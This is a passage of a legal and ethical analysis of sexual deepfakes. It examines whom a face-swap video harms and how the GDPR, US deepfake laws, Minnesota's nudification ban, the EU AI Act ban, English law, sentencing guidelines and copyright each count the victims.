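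Morland thought a jury could find that a sensible reader who knew how alike the two women were might reasonably have concluded that the woman on the telephone was O'Shea. Under a 1910 House of Lords rule, it made no difference that the newspaper had never heard of her. But her claim failed because of the right to freedom of expression. A published summary of the case, *O'Shea v MGN Ltd and Free4Internet Net Limited*, quotes the judge's view that publishers would face "an impossible burden" if they had to check whether every true picture resembled somebody else. Osborne Clarke adds that O'Shea might have had a claim for malicious falsehood if she could have proved that the newspaper chose a lookalike on purpose.

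O'Shea could suffer real harm without having a successful claim. Benn's account of what makes an image "of" someone supports the same conclusion, since no photograph of O'Shea was used to make the advertisement. Benn is less certain about identical twins. If one twin makes pornography, the other may reasonably fear that people will think it is her, but the first can answer that nobody photographed her sister. Benn sees why people might be drawn to both positions.

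A fully generated face can also resemble a real person by accident, and that person may be in a worse position than O'Shea. O'Shea could point to Miss E, a real woman who confirmed that she was in the photograph, but there is no such woman when the face is invented. The person who resembles it can only say that the picture is not of her, which a woman embarrassed by a genuine picture might also say. Growing public awareness of deepfakes may help her, though the Sudanese comments suggest that people often don't think of AI when they react to something shocking.

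It would make little sense to refuse an output because it might resemble a stranger. Face-search software like the program that led Jennifer to her old video could compare a generated face with real ones, but an ordinary-looking face would probably resemble somebody, and a model that refused every resemblance could hardly draw people. It is more useful to ask whether the user wants the likeness of a particular person. If the man asks for an invented woman who looks exactly like his colleague, the likeness is deliberate and the colleague is a face donor.

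### Harm to women as a group

Cha and colleagues trace sexual violence involving images in South Korea from the late 1990s to the deepfake scandals of 2024. They reviewed 47 academic papers, 59 news articles and the history of four laws, and arranged the main cases on a timeline. They then met weekly from October 2024 to May 2025 to look for patterns. They call their method a genealogy, meaning they look for older practices that return in new forms. All six researchers are South Korean women, and they say their own experience informed how they read the material.

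Cases described by Cha and colleagues show how the abuse of one woman can spread to others who resemble her in some way. In 1997, high school students filmed their sexual assault of a younger girl, and the tape became known by her red muffler. Cha and colleagues write that men later used nicknames from such tapes to humiliate any woman who shared the trait the nickname referred to. On Soranet, a website that ran until 2016, users labelled secretly filmed videos of Korean women with a word for domestically made goods.

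A more recent Telegram group, which apparently included serving soldiers, collected photographs of female soldiers for deepfakes and called the women "military supplies". To join, a man had to prove he had sent a sexually harassing message to a female soldier he did not know, chosen by the administrators. The woman who received the message was a victim of the group even if nobody ever made an image of her, and there is probably no much more direct evidence of harm to an undepicted member of a group.

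The number of targets can also frighten women who have not been targeted. During the 2024 scandals, reporters found victims at more than 500 schools. One Telegram room with over 220,000 participants had a bot that could turn a photograph of a woman into a sexual image in five to seven seconds. When an ordinary profile picture is enough, nearly every woman with a photograph online has some reason to worry. Cha and colleagues cite earlier research describing online abuse as a means of reducing women's participation. Some women may well respond by posting less or avoiding public roles, as some face donors do.

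But the South Korean study cannot show how many women have withdrawn, or how much of the hostility they face is due to deepfakes, because the researchers chose prominent cases and interpreted them without a comparison group. The long history they trace is good evidence that the abuse predates AI. It also makes AI's contribution harder to isolate, because much of the contempt they describe existed before AI image generators.

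Research on pornography more generally has not settled the matter. Some feminist philosophers argue that violent pornography makes viewers more tolerant of violence against women, or that pornography subordinates women by making inequality sexually exciting. Benn sympathizes with many of these arguments but writes that a causal connection between pornography and harm has been "notoriously difficult to definitively establish". Men who watch a lot of violent pornography may already differ from men who don't, and researchers could not ethically run an experiment that involved waiting to see whether participants assaulted anyone.

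### Why these people are harder to count

The person whose face is used has a claim as soon as the man makes the video. Most of the others discussed here, such as the sister it might shock or a stranger it might deceive, are harmed only if he or someone else who gets the file lets others see it. A model has to decide whether to generate the video before any of them could have seen it.

A rough estimate of how many people an output will deceive is the chance that somebody shares it, times the number of people who then see it, times the proportion who believe it. If the chance is 10%, the audience 10,000 and the proportion 30%, the expected number is 300. If the chance of sharing is only 1%, the expected number falls to 30, but a video that spreads widely could deceive many thousands. These figures are invented, and a model would seldom have much better ones. Experiments such as Farid's give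 some idea of the proportion who believe, but participants asked to spot fakes are probably more alert than people scrolling through a feed.

Harm can still count when nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Someone who steps on broken glass on a beach has a complaint against whoever left it there, even if that person didn't know who would be cut. Morland likewise thought it clearly foreseeable that a family would pass round a picture that looked like one of its members. A refusal policy can take account of relatives or likely fraud victims as a type without naming any of them. It can do much less about group harm, because a single video normally adds only a little to a pattern that thousands of others have already made. Whether many such small additions can outweigh one person's serious interest is a separate question.

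The same person can also be harmed in more than one way. O'Shea's aunt was one person harmed as a relative, as an unwilling viewer and as a deceived one. Adding the separate totals for relatives, viewers and women would count many people two or three times.

Complaints undercount viewers as well as donors. A viewer who still believes a fake has no reason to report it, and one who has discovered the truth may be too embarrassed to. Abigail Ruvalcaba's daughter said her mother was ashamed. Bigham's figure of $1.4 million includes only the losses of people who managed to find him.

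## How data protection law counts the people in one record

Privacy law already has a method for working out whom a file concerns. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the use of personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (Osborne Clarke's copy of the text). That person is the data subject. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and owes the data subject most of the duties in the GDPR.

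One file can have several data subjects. A photograph of five recognisable people is personal data about all five, and each of them can separately ask the controller for a copy, object to its use or demand its deletion. The man's video has at least one data subject, the woman he works with, and a second if somebody could identify the performer.

### One person's consent covers one person

Under Article 7, a controller that relies on consent must be able to show that the data subject gave it, and the data subject can withdraw it at any time. One adult's consent does not cover another adult in the same picture. Even if the woman at the office agreed to the video, the controller would need a separate legal ground for using the performer's data.

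Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using someone's data, so using it without consent can be lawful. A newspaper can usually print a picture of a crowd without asking everyone in it. Article 9 is stricter about information on a person's sex life, and forbids its use unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. One exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves, and a website could argue that the performer did this when she released her scene. The website would still need one of the six ordinary grounds, and it is unlikely to have one for helping a man put his colleague's face on the performer's body.

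The duty to check consent can extend to a website that publishes other people's advertisements. In a Romanian case, somebody posted an advertisement on 1 August 2018 that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the website's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other websites. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) made the operator of an online marketplace responsible for the personal data in its advertisements. Before publication, the operator must look for advertisements containing sensitive data and verify that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent.

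A man's unsupported statement that his girlfriend has agreed would presumably fail that check. If the same rule applied to a site that hosts face swaps, the site would have to ask about the performer too. But lawyers disagree about how widely the ruling applies (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The case concerned a marketplace that published other people's material, not a company whose model generates the material.

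### Who is identifiable

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, a controller should consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, addresses identifiability in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Under the draft, people are identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names.

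Whom the law counts in a record can depend on who holds the data. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, followed the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors who might be owed compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

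The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* (Inside Privacy) explains that this depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach. The SRB still had to tell the commenters who would receive their data, because it could identify them when it collected the comments. The Court also held that a person counts as identifiable in the transfer itself if the recipient could identify them by cross-checking other information.

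An earlier case, *OC v Commission*, concerned a press release about a researcher whom the EU's anti-fraud office had investigated but did not name. The release was meant for journalists, including investigative ones. The EDPB concludes from this case that a court should judge such a publication by what at least those skilled readers could find out, even if an average reader could not.

The woman's face is an easy case under these rules. The man knows who she is, and her colleagues would recognise her.

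A tattoo does nearly as much to identify the performer. Fans have recognised performers by their tattoos, and *OC v Commission* suggests that once the video is on a public website, the test is what a determined fan could discover. The EDPB also counts means of identification available only through a third party, such as a company with an archive of the performer's other scenes.

If her body has no distinctive marks, whether she is identifiable depends on who holds the video. The man may have taken the scene from a page that credited her, and so know her name. Takedown Piracy could match the recording to its archive if she were a client. An ordinary viewer could not identify her in either way.

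The AI company's position depends largely on what the man uploaded. If he uploaded the original scene, the file showed the performer's own face, so she was a data subject in the upload even if nobody could recognise her in the finished video. Sending that video back to a man who knows who she is would arguably also be a transfer of her personal data, on the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. No court seems to have decided this, but it follows fairly naturally from the rulings. A wholly generated body would normally be nobody's personal data.

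The GDPR may therefore protect more body donors than one would expect from the public debate about faces, though it still protects fewer than Benn's material connection would.

### Where the GDPR asks for a number

Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours to report a data breach to the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The controller must state, where possible, roughly how many data subjects and, separately, how many records the breach concerns. Suppose hackers steal 1,000 face-swap videos from a website, and the videos put the faces of 50 women on the bodies of 200 performers. The breach concerns 1,000 records and up to 250 data subjects, depending on how many performers somebody could identify, but a website that counted only faces would report 50 data subjects.

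Article 35 requires an impact assessment before a controller starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk, such as handling sensitive data on a large scale. Official guidance from 2017, which the EDPB later endorsed, measures scale by the number of data subjects, either as a figure or as a share of the relevant population, along with the volume of data, the duration and the geographical area. It sets no threshold. The guidance lists other signs of high risk, including vulnerable data subjects and new technology, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. A service that undresses people in photographs would easily meet that test. The assessment covers the service as a whole, so it would not give the company a count of the people affected by each request.

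The number of data subjects affected matters again when an authority sets a fine. Article 83 lists it among the factors to consider, along with the damage they suffered. The EDPB's guidance on fines includes people whom an infringement could affect, as well as those it did affect, and gives the factor more weight as the number rises. Authorities can also look at the proportion of customers or citizens affected to judge whether the problem is systemic. They don't multiply a fixed sum by the number of victims, so a second data subject in the man's video would not double his fine.

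Each data subject can sue for compensation for her own loss under Article 82. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the claimant must have suffered some damage beyond the infringement itself, although the damage can be non-material and need not be serious. An authority can fine a controller for wronging a thousand people, but only those who were also harmed can claim compensation.

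### When two people's rights conflict

Suppose the performer asks the website for a copy of the video. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data, but under Article 15(4) providing it must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, and this copy shows another woman's face in a humiliating scene. The website cannot simply refuse. In another Austrian case from 2023, the Court of Justice said that a controller should, where possible, find a way to supply the data that respects the other person's rights. Blurring the woman's face might be enough if the performer only wants to check that the body is hers, but it would be less useful if she needed to prove in court what the man had done with her image.

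The woman at the office may want to know who uploaded the video. Article 15 covers any available information about the source of her data, but the man's identity is also his personal data. His interest in staying anonymous looks weak after he published a sexual fake of her. Still, the website decides first, and a cautious site may tell her to go to court.

The two women can also want different things. The performer might demand that the website delete the video immediately, while the woman whose face it shows needs the website to keep a copy as evidence. Article 17 has an exception for legal claims, so the website could take the video offline and keep a copy with restricted access. Nothing in the GDPR gives the second woman priority simply because viewers recognise her face.

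Computer scientists call the wider problem interdependent privacy. Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia introduced the term in 2013 after studying Facebook apps that could collect information about a user's friends with only the user's permission. They modelled the decision to install an app as a game in which one player's choice affects another's privacy, and found that the players could settle into outcomes that were inefficient for both the users and the platform. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and Facebook estimated that the quiz had exposed the data of up to 87 million people, which would be more than 300 for each person who installed it. Genetic data raise the same problem, because anyone who publishes their genome also reveals something about their siblings.

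A performer who licenses her old scenes to an AI company could expose everyone who appeared with her. The GDPR gives her co-performers their own rights, but they can't use them until they learn about the licence. Article 14 normally requires the company to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort. A company with a very large archive would probably claim that exception.

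### When a private user loses the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. The previous EU law had a nearly identical exemption, and in 2003 the Court of Justice held that it did not cover web pages that an indefinite number of people could open. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church worker, had made the pages about 18 of her colleagues in the parish and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot.

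František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on it. The camera also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption for household activities did not cover him because he was recording a public space, even though he stored the recordings at home and had a good reason to make them. The Court added that his interest in protecting his family could still make the recording lawful.

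The man in the example loses the exemption, at the latest, when he posts the video on a public website. If he keeps it on his own computer, he has a good argument that the GDPR does not apply to him, even if he has wronged both women. The AI company cannot rely on his exemption, because under Recital 18 the GDPR applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for someone else's household activity. The two women could therefore have a GDPR complaint against the company about the video even if they have none against him.

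### Decisions on generated images

Data protection authorities have begun to apply these rules to sexual fakes. In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, complained about nude pictures of their daughters that the app ClothOff had generated from ordinary photographs. The images showed about 20 girls, and some had reached pornographic websites. Spain's authority fined one minor €2,000 and reduced this to €1,200 for prompt payment, a small sum whether it covers one girl or all 20. The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind in Spain, and Reuters' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025) cites Spanish media reports that the fine was the first such penalty in Europe.

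According to *Misuse of deepfakes in Spain* (2025), a commentary by the law firm ECIJA, the authority reasoned that an altered image is still personal data if it can be used to identify a person. An image of a real person's face on a generated body is therefore personal data, but it is unclear from this reasoning how much of a real person's body would be enough to make an image personal data.

datenschutz notizen's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app* reports that on 3 October 2025 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the company behind Clothoff, based in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data. The European Audiovisual Observatory identifies three main violations. The company did not effectively stop minors from using the service or users from uploading pictures of children, and it lacked proper safeguards for the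 data of people in uploaded photographs. It also marked its images with a "Fake" label that was barely visible and easy to remove. This last finding is unusual because a clear label would protect viewers as well as the person shown, although the Garante based it on the GDPR's principles of fairness and accountability.

The Polish authority, UODO, asked the Prosecutor General to act over a generated nude image of a student. Unlawful processing of personal data is a crime in Poland, punishable by up to two years in prison.

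All three cases seem to have involved "nudify" edits, which have no body donor, so none of these authorities had to decide whether a performer's body was her personal data. In February 2026, 61 data protection authorities signed the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, about systems that depict "identifiable individuals without their knowledge and consent". That description covers a performer only if somebody can identify her.

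### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed definition, information would be personal data only for an organisation that could itself identify the person. Sending the information to someone who could identify the person would not make it personal data for the sender. An AI company could then have argued that the performer was not its data subject, even while it sent the video to a man who knew her name.

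The EDPB and the EDPS opposed this in a joint opinion in February 2026. In the EDPB's announcement of the opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, they say the change goes beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a May draft from the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the new definition. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states kept the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed in October.

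Other proposals would affect the numbers that authorities receive. Under the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a controller would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to create a high risk, as a leak of sexual deepfakes almost certainly would be. The draft would also replace the national lists of activities that need an impact assessment with a single EU list, and make it easier to refuse access requests made in bad faith.

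None of these changes is law yet. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A separate omnibus on AI, which includes the EU's ban on nudification apps, amends the AI Act but does not change these provisions.

### People the GDPR leaves out

The GDPR protects the people a file is about, so it does little for people who only see the file. The sister who received the video is not a data subject in it. A website may hold personal data about its viewers, such as a record of what they watched, but this gives them no claim for being deceived by a fake. Under Article 35, the duty to carry out an impact assessment depends on the risk to "natural persons", which could include viewers and relatives. But the assessment need only cover the risks to data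 subjects, so a company could consider the sister but would probably still comply if it ignored her.

Recital 27 also excludes the dead, although member states can set their own rules for them. If the performer has died since she recorded the scene, she may no longer count as a data subject, while the woman whose face replaced hers still does. Training contributors are data subjects while a developer holds recognisable pictures of them, but hardly any would be identifiable in a particular output.

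The performer loses most when someone alters her body until neither fans nor software can recognise it, because the finished video may then contain no personal data about her. If she found out about the editing, she could still complain about it, because it began with a recording that showed her face.

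## How intimate-image law counts victims

Legislators wrote intimate-image laws for videos like the man's, and nearly all of these laws protect the woman whose face he used. Whether they also protect the performer varies, and often depends on a phrase whose drafters were probably not thinking of her. Some laws set a sum of money for each person shown, others for each video or each use of a tool, so the same conduct can lead to very different totals.

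### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an "identifiable individual" online without consent. That person must appear in the image at least in part, along with her "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic (including a unique birthmark or other recognizable feature)". A performer whose face has been replaced with another woman's therefore qualifies if she has a visible tattoo, but probably doesn't if she has no distinctive marks.

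The man may still not have committed a crime against the tattooed performer. The Act has separate offences for authentic images and digital forgeries. A digital forgery is an intimate image made or altered by technological means that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A reasonable viewer would take the man's video for an authentic recording of his colleague, so it is a forgery of the colleague but not obviously of the performer.

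She could argue that everything below the neck is an authentic image of her, but for adults, both offences require that what the image depicts was "not voluntarily exposed by the identifiable individual in a public or commercial setting", and she exposed her body in a commercial scene. Although she never exposed herself under another woman's face, a court would probably see the same body doing the same things. A performer whom a trafficker forced into the original scene has a better case because she exposed nothing voluntarily.

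The Act's removal rules have no such exception. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content must let an identifiable individual report an intimate image that includes her and was published without her consent. The platform has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". The tattooed performer can apparently use this procedure even if the man committed no crime against her. Either woman's request is enough without the other's agreement. A cropped copy is not identical, so it may need a new request.

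The performer could also receive restitution. A court that convicts the man must order restitution as it would under an older federal law on domestic violence and stalking, which defines a victim as the individual harmed as a result of the crime. The performer could argue that the crime against the colleague harmed her too.

The Act gives neither woman an express right to sue, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but NAAG considers it unsettled whether that law covers digital forgeries.

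### The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would settle that question by letting the subject of a forgery sue the people who make, share or solicit it. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. Its findings mention forgeries that put a face "onto the body of a real or fictitious individual", so the drafters knew the body might belong to a second woman. The harms they list, such as losing control over one's likeness, are mostly harms to the woman whose face is used.

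The bill defines an identifiable individual as someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" and whom people can identify by her face, her likeness, a feature such as a birthmark, or information displayed with the image. A caption crediting the performer would therefore be enough to identify her. But she would still face the same obstacle as before, because the forgery must look like an authentic depiction of the person who is suing.

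Another obstacle is that the 2022 law excludes commercial pornographic content unless it was produced through force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion of the person depicted, and the bill would extend that exclusion to forgeries. This would give a defendant an argument against the performer. Read literally, the exclusion might also stop the woman at the office from suing a website that sells deepfakes of her, though the Senate is very unlikely to have intended that.

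The bill was still in the House Judiciary Committee six months after the Senate passed it, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. It will lapse unless the House passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The NO FAKES Act would instead give everyone a federal property right in their own voice and visual likeness, which they could license, according to the law firm Manatt's article *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 version in June.

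The 2025 version covered replicas "readily identifiable" as a particular person, including recordings in which the person really appeared, if "the fundamental character of the performance or appearance has been materially altered". That comes closer to describing Jennifer's complaint than any other US text. But most viewers of a face swap cannot readily identify the performer, so she would usually fail the "readily identifiable" requirement. For each work that broke the 2025 rules, an individual would have owed $5,000 and a company other than an online service $25,000, unless the victim proved larger losses.

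### Laws aimed at the tools

Minnesota's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* regulates the service that makes the image. It forbids the owner of a website or app to let users "nudify" a picture or to do it for them. A person is identifiable if she can be recognised "by the person depicted in the image, or by another person". This definition is unusually favourable to body donors, the performers whose bodies are used in the image. Performers who recognise their own bodies would qualify, though they would still need to convince a judge.

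The definition of "nudify" is narrower. The new image must show an intimate part that the "original unaltered image or video" of an identifiable person did not show, and a reasonable viewer must believe that the part is that person's. Under this definition, the service has nudified the woman at the office, who was clothed in her photograph, but not the performer, whose intimate parts were already visible in the original scene.

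Yet the performer may be able to sue, because the law gives that right to "an individual depicted in an image or video that was nudified". The video counts as nudified because of what the service did to the colleague, and the performer appears in it. She could claim up to three times her actual damages, including those for mental anguish. The drafters may not have intended this, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

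The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also bans marketing or using an AI system to make realistic material of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system for this purpose, or if the system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The man would normally fall outside the ban, because the AI Act does not count people who use a system privately as deployers.

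The regulation probably excludes a recognisable performer, although she seems to fit this definition because the video shows her intimate parts. It makes an exception for manipulation that leaves "the exposure of any depicted intimate parts" no greater than before and does not change the kind of sexual activity shown. Its examples include brightening a picture and changing the background. The face swap likewise leaves the performer as exposed as she was before.

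A provider could try the same argument against the woman at the office. The scene is no more explicit after the swap than before, but her exposure has gone from none to complete. Assessing each person separately, rather than comparing the two files as a whole, must be the right test, since otherwise a ban on sexual deepfakes would miss face swaps, the original kind. The ban's separate reference to generating material also supports this reading. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on its guidelines until 8 January 2027, and those guidelines could settle the point.

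### England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it a crime to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show, another person" in an intimate state without that person's consent. This wording fits both women, because the man's video appears to show his colleague and really does show the performer. The offence doesn't require either woman to be identifiable, so it makes no difference whether the performer has tattoos that someone could recognise.

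The man might rely on an exemption for a film already shared publicly with the consent of the person in it. The performer agreed to the release of her scene, so whether the exemption protects him depends on whether the altered video is still the same film. She has a good argument that it is not, because he changed what it shows.

Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person and to show her in an intimate state. This plainly covers the colleague. The wording allows for images that are partly a real film of the person, which helps the performer, but a court might hold that the video appears to show only the colleague.

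### What each law multiplies

In *Bell v. United States* (1955), the US Supreme Court considered whether one act with two victims was one crime or two. A man had driven two women across a state line for prostitution on one journey, and prosecutors charged him with two offences. The Court held that he had committed one. Congress had not clearly said whether to count women or journeys, so the Court resolved the doubt in the defendant's favour.

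The Take It Down Act is similarly unclear. It punishes publishing a forgery "of an identifiable individual", with up to two years in prison where the victim is an adult. A prosecutor could argue that a fake video of two women contains two forgeries, while a defendant could cite *Bell* to argue that uploading it once is a single offense.

Civil damages are more often counted per victim. In *Doe v. Boland*, a lawyer turned stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to use as exhibits in criminal trials. In 2012, a federal appeals court upheld an award of $300,000, the statutory minimum of $150,000 for each girl. The basic award in the DEFIANCE Act is also $150,000, rising to $250,000 if the conduct is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. To prevent double recovery, the bill bars an award if the defendant is already subject to a judgment under the law used in *Boland* for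 the same conduct, individual and image. One victim's judgment therefore does not stop another victim from claiming.

The most explicit counting of victims is in the federal sentencing rules for child sexual abuse material. Guideline 2G2.1 applies to people who produce it. If an offence exploited more than one child, the judge applies subsection (d)(1) and treats the abuse of each child as if it were "contained in a separate count of conviction", even if the prosecutor brought only one charge.

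The judge then converts the counts into units. The most serious count is one unit. Each other count adds one unit if it is equally serious or up to four levels less serious, half a unit if it is five to eight levels less serious, and nothing if it is nine or more levels less serious. Two units raise the offence level by two, three units by three, and more than five units by five, the maximum.

Suppose a defendant with no criminal record starts at offence level 38, for which the guidelines recommend 235 to 293 months in prison. If he exploited one child, this rule adds nothing, however many files he made. If he exploited two children equally seriously, the level rises to 40 and the range to 292 to 365 months. With three children, the level is 41 and the range is 324 to 405 months. The guidelines are advisory, and the legal maximum for the offence can limit the sentence. Because the increase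 stops at five levels, exploiting six children raises the level by the same amount as exploiting 60.

Guideline 2G2.2, which covers people who distribute or possess such material, counts images instead. At least 10 images add two levels, and 600 or more add five. Each video counts as 75 images.

Two hypothetical offenders illustrate the difference. One makes 40 videos of the same woman, using a separate request for each, and the other makes a single video showing 40 women.

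| Rule | Unit | 40 videos of one woman | One video of 40 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act, basic damages | Person suing | $150,000 | $6 million |
| NO FAKES Act (2025 version), individual maker | Work, for each person suing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Minnesota, maximum penalty for the service | Access, download or use | $20 million | $500,000 |
| Guideline 2G2.1, if the victims were children | Child | No increase | 5 levels |
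| Guideline 2G2.2, if the victims were children | Image | 5 levels | 2 levels |

The DEFIANCE figures assume one award for each plaintiff, and a woman depicted in 40 videos might well ask for more. The Minnesota penalty goes to the state, which spends it on grants to organisations that help crime victims. The EU ban is not in the table because it sets no sum per image or per person. An authority can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the number of people affected is one factor it considers.

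Counting each use of a tool makes sense for deterring a company, which controls how often its tool runs, but it is a poor measure of how many people were hurt. A man who runs the tool 20 times to get one convincing picture has one victim, or two if he started from a performer's scene.

### Why performers rely on copyright

For a performer who finds her body in a face swap, a copyright complaint is usually simpler than using any of these laws. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has pointed out that a privacy claim fails when nobody can attribute the body to a particular person. For a copyright claim, the copyright owner has to show that the video copies protected footage, and matching software can do that even with the face gone. Websites also have a strong incentive to act on copyright notices, because under US law they lose a legal protection if they ignore them.

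The performer may not own the copyright. Someone who films herself for her own subscription site normally does, but a performer who worked for a studio has usually signed her rights away, and may never have had any. Cindy Lee Garcia was paid $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The producer dubbed over her lines and used the footage in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic film, and she received death threats. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that she had no copyright in her performance and could not use copyright to have the film taken down. Garcia was in much the same position as a body donor, since a film-maker had used her recorded body to express something she would never have agreed to.

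Copyright also counts the wrong thing, works instead of people. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, provided the owner registered the work in time. A scene with two performers is one work, so it brings one award, which goes to the owner. If a studio licensed its archive to a deepfake site, there would be no infringement, but the performers would be just as much a part of someone else's abuse.

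When the body is wholly generated, the output usually contains no copied recording, so performers whose scenes trained the model would have to bring a copyright claim over the training itself. The DEFIANCE Act would not change this, because it neither limits nor expands intellectual property law.

### Turning removal rules against lawful work

A rule that makes abusive videos easy to remove can do the same for lawful ones. Under the Take It Down Act, a removal request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has two days to act. It risks action by the Federal Trade Commission if it wrongly leaves the image up but is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, so a cautious platform will remove almost every image reported to it.

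Adult performers are especially exposed to this, because their lawful work looks like the material the Act targets. A hostile ex-partner or an anti-pornography campaigner could falsely claim to be the woman in a scene, or to represent her. The Act has no procedure for the performer to object and no specific penalty for a false request. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse, supported criminal penalties but warned that the removal provision could be misused.

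Honest mistakes could have the same effect. If Kerry O'Shea saw the telephone advertisement today, she might believe that somebody had made a deepfake of her and ask for its removal. Miss E, who really posed for it, would then lose lawful work. A platform could also enforce the colleague's request with software that recognises a recording under a new face. If it applied the software too broadly, it could delete the performer's original scene along with the fake.

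Supporters of the 48-hour rule can answer that a wrongly removed scene can be reposted, while nobody can recall every copy of an abusive video. This is a strong answer for most pictures, but a weaker one for someone who pays her rent from subscriptions, particularly if the platform has no reason to restore anything. US copyright law offers a partial solution. It lets the uploader send a counter-notice, and the website must then restore the material within 14 working days unless the complainant sues. It also makes people liable for knowingly false notices. Congress could add a penalty for knowingly false removal requests without slowing removal. Allowing counter-notices would need more care, because the man who posted the deepfake could send one too.

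### The free-speech objection

Broad bans can also restrict lawful images before anyone has made them. xAI, which makes Grok, raised this objection to the Minnesota law in a lawsuit filed on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. News From The States describes an example from the complaint, an AI-generated image that President Trump posted of himself, the vice president, cabinet members and an unknown woman in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The company argues that the ban could cover the bare-chested men because "intimate part" includes the breast.

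xAI also objects to the size of the penalties. By its calculation, users who made 100,000 banned images could cost a service $50 billion, and it told the court that it would have to cut back Grok's editing features and lose lawful images with them. The Next Web (2026) calls the reading about shirtless men contestable, and notes that the law exempts tools that require real technical skill. The $50 billion is a maximum, and a court could impose far less.

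The district court refused to suspend the law, mainly because of xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). But on 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Neither court has finally decided whether the law violates the First Amendment, and earlier cases do not make the result obvious. California's law on election deepfakes failed on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's election-deepfake law has so far survived a challenge from Elon Musk's company (Fortune, 2026).

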